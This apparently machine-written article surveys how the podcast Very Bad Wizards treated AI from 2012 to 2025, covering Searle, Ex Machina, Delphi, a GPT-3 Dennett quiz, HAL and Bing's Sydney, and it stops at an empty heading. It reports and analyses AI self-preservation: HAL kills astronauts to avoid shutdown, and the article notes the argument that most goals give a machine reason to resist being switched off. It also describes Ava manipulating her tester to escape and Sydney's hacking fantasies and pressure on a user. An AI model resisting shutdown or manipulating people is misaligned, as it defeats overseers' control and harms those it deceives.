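# Very Bad Wizards on artificial intelligence and chatbots

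## The podcast and its first discussions of machine minds, 2012 to mid-2021

Very Bad Wizards is a podcast in which the philosopher Tamler Sommers and the psychologist David Pizarro talk about ethics, the mind, films and fiction. It began in August 2012 and reached Episode 342 in October 2026. The hosts discuss artificial intelligence (AI) occasionally, usually prompted by a film, paper, product or guest. Their conversations about it run from the Turing test in 2015 to chatbots in 2026.

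Both hosts study morality, but in different disciplines. Sommers teaches at the University of Houston and has written books on honor and on moral responsibility across cultures. Pizarro, at Cornell University, studies how people make moral judgments and how emotions, especially disgust, influence them, according to the biographies on the Very Bad Wizards site. They met at an ethics conference and had been arguing "(and occasionally agreeing)" ever since, they wrote in a launch announcement that the blog Integral Options (2012) reprinted.

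A new Very Bad Wizards episode comes out about every two weeks and typically lasts an hour and a half. Most episodes open with a shorter, often comic segment in which the hosts discuss an odd new study or a piece of news. The main segment is usually devoted to one text, film, paper or guest. Most of the AI material is in the opening segments.

For most episodes, the main written record is the episode notes, which consist of a description and links. Pizarro said on the show in April 2020 that Sommers writes them and he posts them. The notes list the topics, often as a string of joking questions, but rarely include what the hosts concluded. The 2020 episode also has a transcript, but it is computer-generated and doesn't name the speakers, so only context can show which host made a remark. The "ai" tag on the Very Bad Wizards site covers five episodes, the earliest from December 2021, and leaves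 out a 2015 episode with AI in its title.

In the first episode of Very Bad Wizards, *Brains, Robots, and Free Will* (2012), the hosts discussed robots as a way of talking about people. They took up popular writers such as Sam Harris and Jerry Coyne, who doubt that free will exists. Both hosts thought that neuroscience added little to that case beyond the familiar fact that humans are natural, biological creatures. Pizarro then asked whether we are all like Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. If a person's choices have causes that go back before birth, it is hard to say why the person can properly be blamed and a well-built robot cannot. Three years later, the hosts asked what a machine would need before anyone should credit it with intelligence.

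### Tests for a thinking machine

Episode 72, *Tweenie Turing Tests, AI, and Ex Machina*, came out on 28 July 2015 and runs for 93 minutes. The guest was the philosopher Josh Weisberg, who had written a chapter on self-preservation and Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Much of the first hour was about AI, after a few minutes on the television series *Mr. Robot*. The podcast's notes for the episode list these questions: what it means for a machine to acquire intelligence, what the proper test is, how much processing power it would take, whether computers shed light on human thinking, and why John Searle is trapped in a Chinese room.

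The best-known test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to settle, so in 1950 he replaced it with a party game. A man, a woman and a questioner sit apart and exchange typed messages. The questioner tries to work out which of the two is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing proposed having a machine take the man's part and asking whether questioners would be wrong as often as before. In the version most people know today, the questioner talks to a person and a program, and the program passes if the questioner cannot tell which is which.

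Turing guessed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

The test is based only on conversation, so it does not matter what the machine is made of or how it produces its replies. Critics have objected to this. A lecturer at the University of Oxford (2018) taught Searle's argument alongside one from the philosopher Ned Block, nicknamed "Blockhead". Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a given length and looks up its next line. No real machine could store that much, but in principle it would pass the test without thinking.

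In his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the ones it lists to send back, without knowing that the slips are questions or that he is answering them. The book is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. *The Giant File Room* (2019), on the blog Logos con carne, recasts him as a clerk in a very large archive who gets his requests by air tube, which gives a better sense of the scale.

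So the room passes a Turing test in Chinese, but the man in it does not understand a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols by their shape according to rules. Searle concluded that if doing this gave the man no understanding, it gives a computer none either, however good the program.

The main reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rule book, characters and scratch paper understands Chinese, and the man is just one component, like a processor. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the looking up in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think this assumes what it needs to prove. They argue that the man's head would now hold a second set of processes,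 and that asking him in English whether he understands Chinese would test only the first set. Their argument seems stronger than Searle's. He has shown that understanding need not pass from a program to the man who carries it out, which is less than he wanted to show. But it doesn't follow that the system understands Chinese. To establish that, somebody would have to say what understanding consists of.

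Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room passes the Turing test, then asks whether passing shows understanding. One sceptic, in Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, misses this point in calling the argument a complicated and improbable form of the test, but may be partly right to suspect that Searle chose Chinese because it would mystify his readers. People still disagree about the answer to Searle's question. The writer Robert Wright, in *Does AI Understand Things?*, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the argument is dead, while Sommers and Pizarro included it when they ranked thought experiments on Very Bad Wizards in May 2026.

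The last half hour or so of Episode 72 was about *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's film of the same year. A programmer, Caleb, spends a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to test a robot named Ava. Turing's test separated the questioner from the machine, but Nathan lets Caleb see the machinery in Ava's body to test whether he will still believe she is conscious. He does, and he plans to free her. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. Nathan dies, and Ava escapes with Caleb's help, leaving him locked in the house.

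If Ava has a mind, she is a prisoner and owes little to a man who came to help her jailer. If she merely produces whatever behaviour will get her out, Caleb has mistaken that behaviour for understanding, much as the people outside Searle's room did. Sommers took her side. In the episode notes, which call her "Eva", Pizarro tries to "assert his feminist bonafides" and Sommers turns out to be "the real feminist". This is a joke, which Sommers made about himself if he was already writing the notes in 2015, and it leaves out what Pizarro argued. Siding with Ava means at least treating her interests as counting for their own sake, which philosophers call having moral status, though cheering for a film character doesn't commit anyone to much about real machines.

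### Peter Singer on AI, and a study of love robots

By April 2020 the hosts had a different worry about AI, which concerned charity. Their guest in Episode 186 was Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, a philosopher who holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone it affects. His work helped inspire effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and that was the subject of a 2023 episode. Singer told them that effective altruists now aimed to help animals, help people alive today, and reduce the long-term risk of human extinction. GiveWell, which recommends charities and sponsored Singer's episode, had chosen to keep focusing on people's immediate needs.

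Pizarro said that he and Sommers both worried that the growing attention to AI risk, the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, might be "distracting us from our current problems". He said that the whole matter was very uncertain and that anyone could easily claim vast benefits by counting future generations. He also found it suspicious that the people who felt most threatened by the technology were those who worked on it. He granted that an AI takeover would be terrible.

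Singer disputed the point that Pizarro had conceded. He thought that a machine without consciousness that turned the whole world into paper clips because of a programming error would clearly be a disaster. But if the AI were conscious, capable of better and more enjoyable experiences than ours, and wise about how to create more of them, he said, "maybe that's not a bad thing". This follows directly from his kind of utilitarianism, which holds that only states of consciousness are good or bad in themselves, whether or not they are human.

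On the main question, Singer agreed with the hosts that the uncertainty was a problem. By some estimates, a takeover might still be 50 years away, in which case people 30 years on would know far more about the risk and would find the precautions of 2020 laughable. This argument depends almost wholly on the date, which Singer offered only as a possibility. If a takeover were ten years away, the same reasoning would favour starting on precautions at once.

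One of the hosts then asked whether intelligent machines would naturally become utilitarians or Kantians, who think it wrong to use a person merely as a means, whatever good comes of it. Singer said the answer depends on what ethics is based on. If ethics is a matter of reason, machines that reason better than people should arrive at the correct theory. Singer thinks that theory is utilitarianism, so he expected the machines to be utilitarian and wasn't worried about Kantian ones.

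This answer assumes that reason can criticise desires, and the conversation turned to that assumption next. Singer had once been closer to David Hume, who held that reason only works out how to satisfy desires and cannot criticise them. He gave up that view partly because of Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and so accepts ten hours of torture on a Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on a Monday. Singer cannot accept that such a man is rational. Sommers was unconvinced, because he does not trust his intuitions about a person who could never exist. Nobody brought the discussion back to machines, but if Hume is right, a brilliant machine could go on making paper clips for ever without any error in its reasoning, and Singer would lose his grounds for optimism.

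The exchange on AI took about four and a half minutes. Two weeks later, Episode 187 opened with a segment partly about robots, before a discussion of the film *The Third Man*. The episode notes include questions about whether listeners are more excited about sex robots or "platonic love robots", which would make them more jealous if they found a partner with one, and whether evolutionary psychology can explain the differences between men's and women's answers. Evolutionary psychologists have long predicted that men will mind sexual infidelity more, because a man risks raising another man's child, and that women will mind emotional infidelity more, because a woman risks losing her partner's support. A robot rival would be an interesting test because it cannot father a child. If men resent a sex robot anyway, either their jealousy responds to the appearance of infidelity rather than the actual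 risk of raising another man's child, or the theory is wrong.

### Copied minds in SOMA

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang joined the hosts on 25 May 2021 for Episode 213, *What Is It Like To Be a Robot Fish Man?* The hosts had already discussed his stories three times. In this episode they discussed *SOMA*, a video game in which the player controls Simon Jarrett, who has a brain scan in Toronto and wakes up a hundred years later in an underwater research station. This Simon is a copy running in a machine body, and the man who was scanned died long ago.

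Later in the game, Simon needs a body that can survive deeper water. His companion Catherine, herself a scan, copies him into one. The player now sees through the eyes of the new Simon and must decide whether to switch off the old one, who is still sitting in his chair, or leave him to wake up alone. Near the end, the two copy themselves into a virtual world aboard a spacecraft, and this time the player's view stays with the Simon who remains on the sea floor.

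Philosophers call this fission, and Parfit built a famous argument on it. Suppose that one person becomes two, each with all of the original's memories and character. The original cannot be identical with both, since they are two different people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So, strictly, the original is neither of them and has ceased to exist. But if only one copy had come through, everybody would say that he had survived, and it is strange to count two successes as a failure. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is not identity but that somebody continues one's mental life, which more than one person can do. Sommers wrote in the Very Bad Wizards notes that this "really should count as our Parfit episode", though the hosts later devoted an episode, *Nobody's Parfit*, to Parfit's 1971 paper.

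According to the notes, *SOMA* was Pizarro's "worst nightmare", a first-person version of stepping into a transporter. A *Star Trek* transporter takes a person apart and builds an exact match somewhere else. Because only one version exists at a time, it is easy to believe that the person has travelled. *SOMA* leaves the original Simon in his chair, and with both Simons in the room it is much harder to believe that anyone has moved.

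All of this assumes that a scanned brain running on a machine is conscious, which Searle would deny. He considered a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, and compared it to a man opening and shutting valves on water pipes laid out like that brain. Neither the man nor the pipes, he said, would understand Chinese. On this view, there is no conscious person in Simon's diving suit to be left behind. The notes also mention what it is like to be conscious without a body. Catherine, a mind on a chip that is aware only when Simon plugs her into something, is the clearest example. If consciousness depends on a living body, no amount of detail in a brain scan would make the copy conscious.

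Sommers had told Singer a year earlier that he distrusted intuitions about impossible people. The topics with Chiang included "the problem with thought experiments" and how video games can make philosophical problems vivid. Part of Sommers's complaint doesn't apply to a game. Parfit's reader has only a paragraph to go on, but the player spends hours as Simon before the copying happens, and so reacts to a situation they have in some sense been through.

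The next episode opened with a segment on an algorithm that could predict political orientation from a single profile photo with 72 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would be right half the time if liberals and conservatives were equally common. The question in the notes was whether Big Brother was around the corner, which is a fear about the people who would own such a tool.

### Moloch and the benevolent machine

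In episode 221, *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords* (September 2021), the hosts discussed "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander ends by hoping for a machine in charge. Listeners had long asked them to discuss it. Moloch is a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Alexander uses the name for situations in which everyone acts sensibly but helps produce a result nobody wants.

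One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water. Its waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month, and a filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If *k* farms run without filters, then

- a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars;
- a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars.

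With every filter on, each farm makes $700. An owner who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only the $1 that his own waste costs him, so he makes $999 while the others drop to $699. Every other owner would also gain $299 by disconnecting, whatever the rest do. Once 400 have disconnected, the polluters make $600 each, less than the $700 they made when all the filters were on. When no filters are left on, everyone earns nothing. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree explains Moloch through an arms race, in which each country spends more on weapons because it presumes that its enemies are doing so, and all of them have less left for their citizens.

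Alexander thinks that most of history has this shape, and that a few things have kept it bearable. Competitors have had enough spare resources to survive some waste. Physical limits, such as workers' need for sleep, have restrained competition. Companies and governments have had to please customers and voters, and people have sometimes managed to coordinate. He expects technology to erode these protections. An employer can run machines around the clock, for instance. In the long run, competition would then eliminate everything people value that does not help somebody to win. No competitor can stop this, because whoever holds back loses. Stopping it would take something strong enough to overrule all the competitors and committed to human values. Alexander's candidate is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

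The notes on Very Bad Wizards list three complaints about him, all phrased as questions. The most substantial is that his picture of human nature ignores the work of Joseph Henrich and Robert Frank. Henrich, an anthropologist, argues that humans live by norms they absorb from their culture, and that groups with cooperative norms have tended to outlast groups without them. Frank, an economist, argues that emotions such as guilt and anger make cooperation possible among people who would otherwise cheat, because people who would feel terrible about cheating can be trusted when nobody is looking, and others can often recognize them. Frank had been a guest on the podcast in 2016, when the notes linked to a 2012 paper on judging strangers' trustworthiness that he and Pizarro had written with several colleagues. In one of the paper's experiments, a robot's use of particular gestures changed how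 much people trusted it.

In the fish farm example, an owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, so he will keep it running if he would pay $300 a month to avoid guilt, a neighbour's contempt or the loss of a friend. Alexander leaves these motives out of his calculation. He could answer that he does list coordination among the things that hold Moloch back, and that guilt and reputation work best among people who know one another, less well between corporations, and hardly at all between nuclear powers. He could also answer that Henrich's cooperative groups prevailed by competing with other groups, so the trap remains, but between groups instead of individuals. The objection therefore weakens his claim about the past more than his fear about the future.

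Another complaint is that Alexander is too friendly to Nick Land, a philosopher whose outlook the notes describe as "neo-social Darwinism". Land thinks it is futile to resist the forces of competition. Alexander quotes him at length and takes him seriously but disagrees with him, since the purpose of Alexander's machine is to defeat those forces.

The final complaint in the notes is "why does he have to go transhumanist at the end?!" Transhumanists want to use technology to take humanity beyond its natural limits, and Alexander considers himself one. The notes don't argue against his proposal, but there is a serious objection to it. Companies and countries would have to build the superintelligence, and they compete just as the fish farmers do. A developer that spends an extra year making sure its machine shares human values may lose to one that doesn't. Alexander's solution depends on people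 winning one such race without cutting corners, which by his own account they almost never do.

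## From Ask Delphi to ChatGPT and Sydney, late 2021 to 2023

### Moral verdicts from Ask Delphi

The machines in the podcast's earlier conversations were mostly fictional, but in Episode 227, *A Terrible Master* (21 December 2021), the hosts tried a real one called Ask Delphi. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, had launched the free website that October. Visitors typed in an action or question and received a short moral verdict, such as "It's wrong" or "It's rude".

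Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), from a language model that could already answer common-sense questions. They trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, collected from crowd workers. Delphi learned which verdicts people tend to attach to which descriptions, then extrapolated to cases nobody had judged. In an example from Nautilus, it classed beating up an ocelot for toys as wrong. Its verdicts could also change sensibly with small changes in wording. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

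Delphi matched the crowd workers' verdicts on 92.8 per cent of the judgments that the researchers had held back from training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The score measures agreement with a group of people, mostly American, and not moral insight. The test cases also came from the same collection as the training data.

Delphi did much worse on the stranger questions that the public asked. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes two failures that Jiang and colleagues reported themselves. Delphi rated genocide as wrong but acceptable "if it creates jobs", and torturing a cat in secret as cruel but okay "if others don't see it". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it also answered "It's okay" about a white man walking towards you at night and gave a racist answer about a black man. *Moral disagreement*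 argues that such mistakes don't discredit crowdsourcing itself, since a better model could learn from the same crowd which details matter. That may be true of the cat example, but it is less reassuring about racism, because a model can accurately learn a crowd's racism.

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive system, which predicts what people would say about an action without claiming that they are right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to them, argues that a model cannot give moral verdicts without reinforcing some norms. That seems right about the website at least, because a visitor who asks whether something is OK and reads "It's wrong" has received a moral judgment despite the disclaimer.

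The Very Bad Wizards notes include only one of the verdicts the hosts got from Delphi, that "just the tip" is "rude". Delphi used the same word for throwing a meatball. According to the notes, the hosts then "almost get into a big fight" about whether AI could produce ethical robots, and they promise the argument for a future episode.

The hosts do not seem to have had an argument about ethical robots, at least under that name. The notes for May 2022 to April 2024 don't list one, and the debate with Robert Wright in Very Bad Wizards' *The Wright Stuff* (2026) was about how much AI will change. They came closest in August 2022, when a quiz about a philosopher led them to ask whether a machine could be evil.

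### Daniel Dennett or a computer

Episode 242, *Losing My Religion* (2 August 2022), opened with a quiz that tested whether the hosts could tell an AI from Daniel Dennett, an analytic philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher and "friend of the show", had published the quiz and its first results on his blog a week earlier.

The AI was GPT-3, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser trained it further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, as they describe in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023). They asked Dennett ten questions, on topics such as God, the self and animal suffering, and he wrote a short answer to each. They then put the same questions to the model. For each one, they kept the first four answers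 that met mechanical rules, chiefly about length, and they rejected only two answers overall for other reasons. Participants saw all five answers to a question together and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers expected experts on Dennett to get at least 80 per cent right. The 25 experts averaged 51 per cent, and 302 readers of the blog, many of them with philosophy degrees, averaged 48 per cent. Another 98 people, recruited online and mostly unfamiliar with Dennett, got 24 per cent, which was not reliably better than guessing. The format was hard because one convincing machine answer out of four was enough to mislead an expert. No expert chose any of the nine weakest machine answers.

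One of the hosts took the quiz on air and scored two out of ten, though he skipped some questions. The other had taken it earlier and scored three. Someone guessing at random would average two and would get three or more about a third of the time, so the scores don't show that either host could recognise Dennett's answers. Both admitted they hadn't read carefully.

Their mistakes were reasonable, though. When asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs, the model produced an answer that mentioned Rodney Brooks's work at MIT. Both hosts chose this answer, as did 11 of the 25 experts. Only five experts chose Dennett's own reply, which ended by recommending the old-fashioned method, "have a baby". Both hosts also fell for an answer about visiting chimpanzee rehabilitation centres and seeing a chimpanzee whose hands leprosy had nearly destroyed. People tend to treat such details as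 signs that the writer was there, but an LLM can produce them even if no one made the visit.

One host thought that GPT-3 had an easy job because it could search everything Dennett had written, but GPT-3 produces its answers a piece at a time, using numbers set during training, without looking anything up. It can still memorise passages, so Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked for copying. In 3,240 words of GPT-3's answers, they found only 21 strings of six or more words that also appeared in the training texts, and most were stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". A plagiarism checker flagged no overlap with Dennett's work.

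The hosts still wondered whether the model was just a clever way of copying and pasting. One of them, playing the part of Dennett, replied that the same could be asked about people, who constantly repeat things they have read. They then discussed a dispute between Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander. DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus took such mistakes as evidence that these programs don't think as people do. Alexander answered that the programs kept improving and that people, especially small children, make ridiculous mistakes too. One host agreed with Marcus about how the programs work but thought it hardly mattered if a machine was right 97 per cent of the time.

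Schwitzgebel had insisted that the quiz was not a Turing test, since nobody could ask the model a follow-up question. His larger worry, in The Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022), was machines that people can no longer confidently classify as tools. Denying such machines rights may be as bad as slavery, but granting them rights may mean sacrificing human lives for things with no interests. He and the philosopher Mara Garza therefore recommend building only machines whose moral status is clear either way. This would spare people the dilemma, but developers would need to know where the unclear cases begin, and philosophers disagree about that.

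The episode notes raise the question of when to fear "what AIs are gonna do to us, or what we're doing to them". One host thought that which worry people chose revealed something about them, and both had more sympathy for Schwitzgebel's worry. But they also repeated the complaint from Singer's 2020 visit that all this distracts from more urgent problems. One of them said the idea of a machine that wants to conquer the world sounded like people projecting their own desires onto computers.

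They worried more that a program trained on everything people post online could become as vicious as the worst posts, as a Twitter chatbot had when it began repeating Nazi slogans. The program would not need to be conscious. "Zombies can be evil", one of them said, meaning the philosophers' imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unconscious machine must be harmless. It also weakens their own objection to fears of a takeover, because a machine that can be vicious without feelings could presumably seek control without them.

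### HAL, ChatGPT and Sydney

Two months later, in Episode 247 (18 October 2022), the hosts discussed Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* with the writer Sam Harris, whose views on free will they had criticised in their first episode. In the film, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL reports that a part is about to fail, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. They discuss disconnecting HAL, who reads their lips and kills all of the crew except Dave Bowman. Bowman shuts HAL down, and a recording then reveals the purpose of the mission, which HAL knew but the two astronauts who were awake did not.

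The Very Bad Wizards notes suggest that HAL either planned the mutiny from the start or malfunctioned because the space officials had deceived the crew. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name supports the second explanation. In it, HAL breaks down because he was built to report the truth but ordered to hide it. The film leaves this out, and the next episode's notes include the question of how much the novel should affect our understanding of Kubrick's version.

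HAL's actions can also be explained by his mission, which he cannot complete if the astronauts switch him off. This explanation requires neither malice nor a breakdown. People who worry about AI risk argue that almost any goal would give a real machine the same reason to avoid being shut down. This at least partly answers the August complaint about projection, since HAL could kill the crew without sharing the human love of power.

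OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, on 30 November 2022. Episode 251 followed on 20 December, with a main segment on Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Immortal" and what Very Bad Wizards called "some thoughts on the utterly shameless ChatGPT". The notes link to an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, "The banality of ChatGPT", but don't explain why ChatGPT is "shameless". The word would suit a program that can invent a book and recommend it as confidently as a real one, a problem with chatbots that the journalist Derek Thompson described on The Ringer a few months later.

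By Episode 255 (28 February 2023), the chatbot in the news was Sydney. Microsoft had added a chatbot made with OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and given it hidden instructions that called it Sydney. On Valentine's Day, Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked to it for two hours. He asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide and repress, and the chatbot answered with fantasies about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. The Irish Times (2023) reprinted Roose's account as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why*. He wrote that the chatbot later declared out of nowhere that it loved him, and told him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife.

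Other users had trouble with the chatbot too. When one correctly said that the year was 2023, it told him he had "not been a good user". It scolded Ben Thompson, whose Stratechery article the hosts linked to, for being a bad researcher. He then started again and coaxed it into inventing an AI that was its opposite. Microsoft responded to Roose's article by limiting the length of conversations, at one point to five replies. The chatbot also stopped discussing its feelings.

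An article in the AI Incident Database compares Sydney's conversation with Roose to improvised theatre, in which an actor accepts whatever a partner suggests and adds to it. An LLM similarly continues the text so far. Roose asked about a dark hidden self, and in the stories and forum posts that such models learn from, a machine with a dark hidden self soon wants to escape or falls in love. This explains the fantasies well but the declaration of love less well, since Roose had not asked for one. In either case, the words are weak evidence of feeling, because the model would have written a fictional character's love letters in the same way.

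The segment's description in the notes is a joke: "watch out ladies - Sydney the Bing chatbot is coming to steal your man." Sydney had no body, so it was a real-life version of the "platonic love robot" from the 2020 episode, although Roose was unsettled rather than tempted. Part of the opening of Episode 257, in March 2023, was about whether algorithms can "optimize our well-being", a question prompted by a Wired article whose author had let an algorithm try to do this.

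### One word to prove you are human

Episode 260 (9 May 2023) opened with the hosts asking what single word or sentence a person should say to distinguish themselves from an AI. The notes link to an unattributed "One word Turing test", but the idea matches "A Minimal Turing Test", a 2018 study by John McCoy and Tomer Ullman. Participants imagined that they and a clever robot could each say one word to a judge, who would kill whichever one he took for the machine. "Love" was the most common choice, but "poop" seemed the most human when other participants compared pairs of popular answers.

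People apparently expected a machine to be cold, so they tried to sound warm, but the judges were more convinced by a childish word, "poop." Neither answer would distinguish people from machines for long. A chatbot can say "poop" as easily as a person can, and later models can learn the winning word from the published study.

LLMs have since done well in full conversations too. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) notes that in Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a suitable persona, as the human more often than they picked the real people. Judges were especially likely to be right when they decided that somebody was human because that person didn't know something. These programs could be identified because they knew too much, although Turing had expected machines to struggle to seem intelligent enough.

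### Effective altruism's turn to AI risk

The psychologist Vlad Chituc returned to the podcast for Episode 274, *Can I Get a Kidney Voucher?* (13 December 2023). The hosts talked to him about effective altruism and about the kidney he had donated to a stranger. The questions in the show notes included whether the movement's turn to long-term goals "like preventing evil AI" was inevitable, and whether it had strayed too far from Peter Singer and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

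Singer argued in 1972 that anyone passing a child drowning in a pond should save the child, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. He said distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should also give money to save children abroad. Effective altruists added the idea of measuring how much good each charity does with a dollar. Charities differ enormously in this, and a donor who cares about the people being helped should want to know which does the most.

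Longtermists, who give priority to the distant future, apply Singer's point about distance to time. They hold that someone born in a thousand years counts as much as someone alive today. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can appear to outweigh any ordinary charity.

Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and that $10 million of research would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, the research would save a million future lives. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 2,000 with the same money. Even if the research cut the risk by only three in a billion, it would save more lives than the charity. Many effective altruists think AI is among the most likely causes of extinction and that too few people work on preventing it, so a movement associated with mosquito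 nets came to fund AI research.

But nobody can tell whether a research grant cuts the risk by one in a million, one in a trillion or not at all, and it might even increase the risk. Pizarro had made a similar complaint to Singer in 2020. The argument also assumes that it is a loss if people who might have existed never do. Many philosophers reject this because they think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people.

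Singer's principles made the turn easy but not inevitable. A donor can agree that distance and time don't matter and still refuse to give money on the basis of probabilities that nobody can estimate. The episode's notes link to both kinds of reaction, from the movement's early years and later, including Amia Srinivasan's critical essay "Stop the Robot Apocalypse" and Dylan Matthews's report on a weekend at Google that left him worried about the movement's direction. Both sides had sponsored the podcast: GiveWell, whose sponsorship included this episode, and, in 2022, 80,000 Hours, which steers people towards careers that reduce long-term risks, including those from AI.

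## AI companions, brain studies and claims of hype, 2024 to 2025

Seven weeks after the conversation about effective altruism, the hosts returned to robots. They opened Very Bad Wizards' *Episode 277* (2024), from 30 January, with a psychology paper on how people judge a man who sexually assaults a sex robot. Over the next two years, AI came up mostly when the hosts picked apart a new paper or product before the main topic.

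### Judging an assault on a robot

"When does 'no' mean no? Insights from sex robots", published in the journal *Cognition*, treated the robot as a victim, unlike the 2020 jealousy study, in which it was a rival. The researchers, Grigoreva, Rottman and Tasimi, were mainly interested in human victims. People blame an attacker more or less depending on who the victim is, but the reason is hard to isolate because readers bring their own assumptions about a victim's age, race or class. The researchers thought of a robot as a "clean canvas" whose traits they could set one at a time.

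Participants in the four studies read short stories. In one, Daniel owns a humanlike robot, Cinnamon, and ignores its protests. The researchers varied Cinnamon's agency (the ability to think and act for itself) and experience (the ability to feel). Participants then rated statements such as "Daniel should be punished" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). For the second study, the researchers rewrote the story as a newspaper report in which neighbours hear noises and call the police. One host compared this to a domestic dispute with an Alexa.

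The kind of mind Cinnamon had in the story affected how people judged Daniel. But one of the hosts noticed that the ratings for blame and punishment rarely rose above 50, which meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. A rise from 30 to 45, for example, would mean that people objected less to blaming Daniel, not that they thought he had wronged anybody. The researchers had also combined blame and punishment into one score, and one host was willing to bet that the punishment ratings alone were much lower.

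The hosts also thought participants probably brought assumptions to the case, because "Cinnamon" sounded to the hosts like a stripper's name. One host found it bizarre to trust anyone's answers about such a case, much as Sommers had distrusted intuitions about Parfit's man who doesn't care about Tuesdays.

Even a perfect version of this study could not show that a robot has moral status, because the researchers told participants what Cinnamon could feel. The results are evidence about what people think would follow if a robot could suffer, but not about whether any robot can. Consent doesn't settle the matter either. Eskens's *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* starts from the fact that sex with children and unconscious people is wrong because they cannot consent. A robot cannot consent either, yet most people think that using one for sex is permissible. The obvious reply is that the consent requirement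 exists to protect someone, and a machine without experiences or interests doesn't need that protection. Whether sex with a robot requires its consent then depends on whether it has experiences or interests, which no survey can measure.

One of the studies also asked about Daniel's character, and those ratings did not change with the description of the robot. This makes sense if people were judging what his behaviour revealed about him. The hosts said that you might not want to punish such a man, but you wouldn't want him dating your daughter.

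### A necklace for company

Sommers and Pizarro began *Episode 292* (September 2024) with a trailer for "friend", an AI necklace. According to the episode notes, the necklace in the trailer goes on hikes with its owners, interrupts their favourite shows and is present at a first kiss.

The device is a small disc with a microphone, worn on a cord around the neck. It listens to its surroundings and texts its owner, sometimes unprompted. Register (2024), writing on an Oxford ethics blog, quotes the company's website, which described the necklace as "always listening and forming their own internal thoughts" and as having "free will" about when to get in touch. A program, such as a phone's calendar, can send unprompted messages without thoughts or free will. Some of the writers in the podcast's first episode had denied that even people have free will.

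Register was more worried about the recordings, because the website did not make clear how long the company might keep them or what it might do with them. Someone who buys the necklace has at least chosen to have a microphone around, but the person they are kissing may not have.

The necklace's inventor, Avi Schiffmann, had earlier worked on a similar one, Tab. The podcast episode *Traumagotchi Redeemed?* (2024) links to an article whose headline announced that Tab had raised $1.9 million "to replace God". Friend reached customers, and by the autumn of 2025 it had posters in the New York subway with the slogan "I'll ride the subway with you", which provoked a backlash. The newsletter Creative Good quotes a Wired review, "I Hate My Friend", which called the necklace's comments "snarky and unhelpful" and complained that it could make other people uneasy. Schiffmann defended it that December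 on the CNN podcast Terms of Service, in *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace* (2025). The episode's case for the necklace was that it adds to human friendships without replacing them, and that users find it helps them handle their emotions and gain confidence. That may be true of some users, but reports from satisfied customers can't show whether they end up seeing their friends more or less.

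### DeepSeek and warnings about AGI

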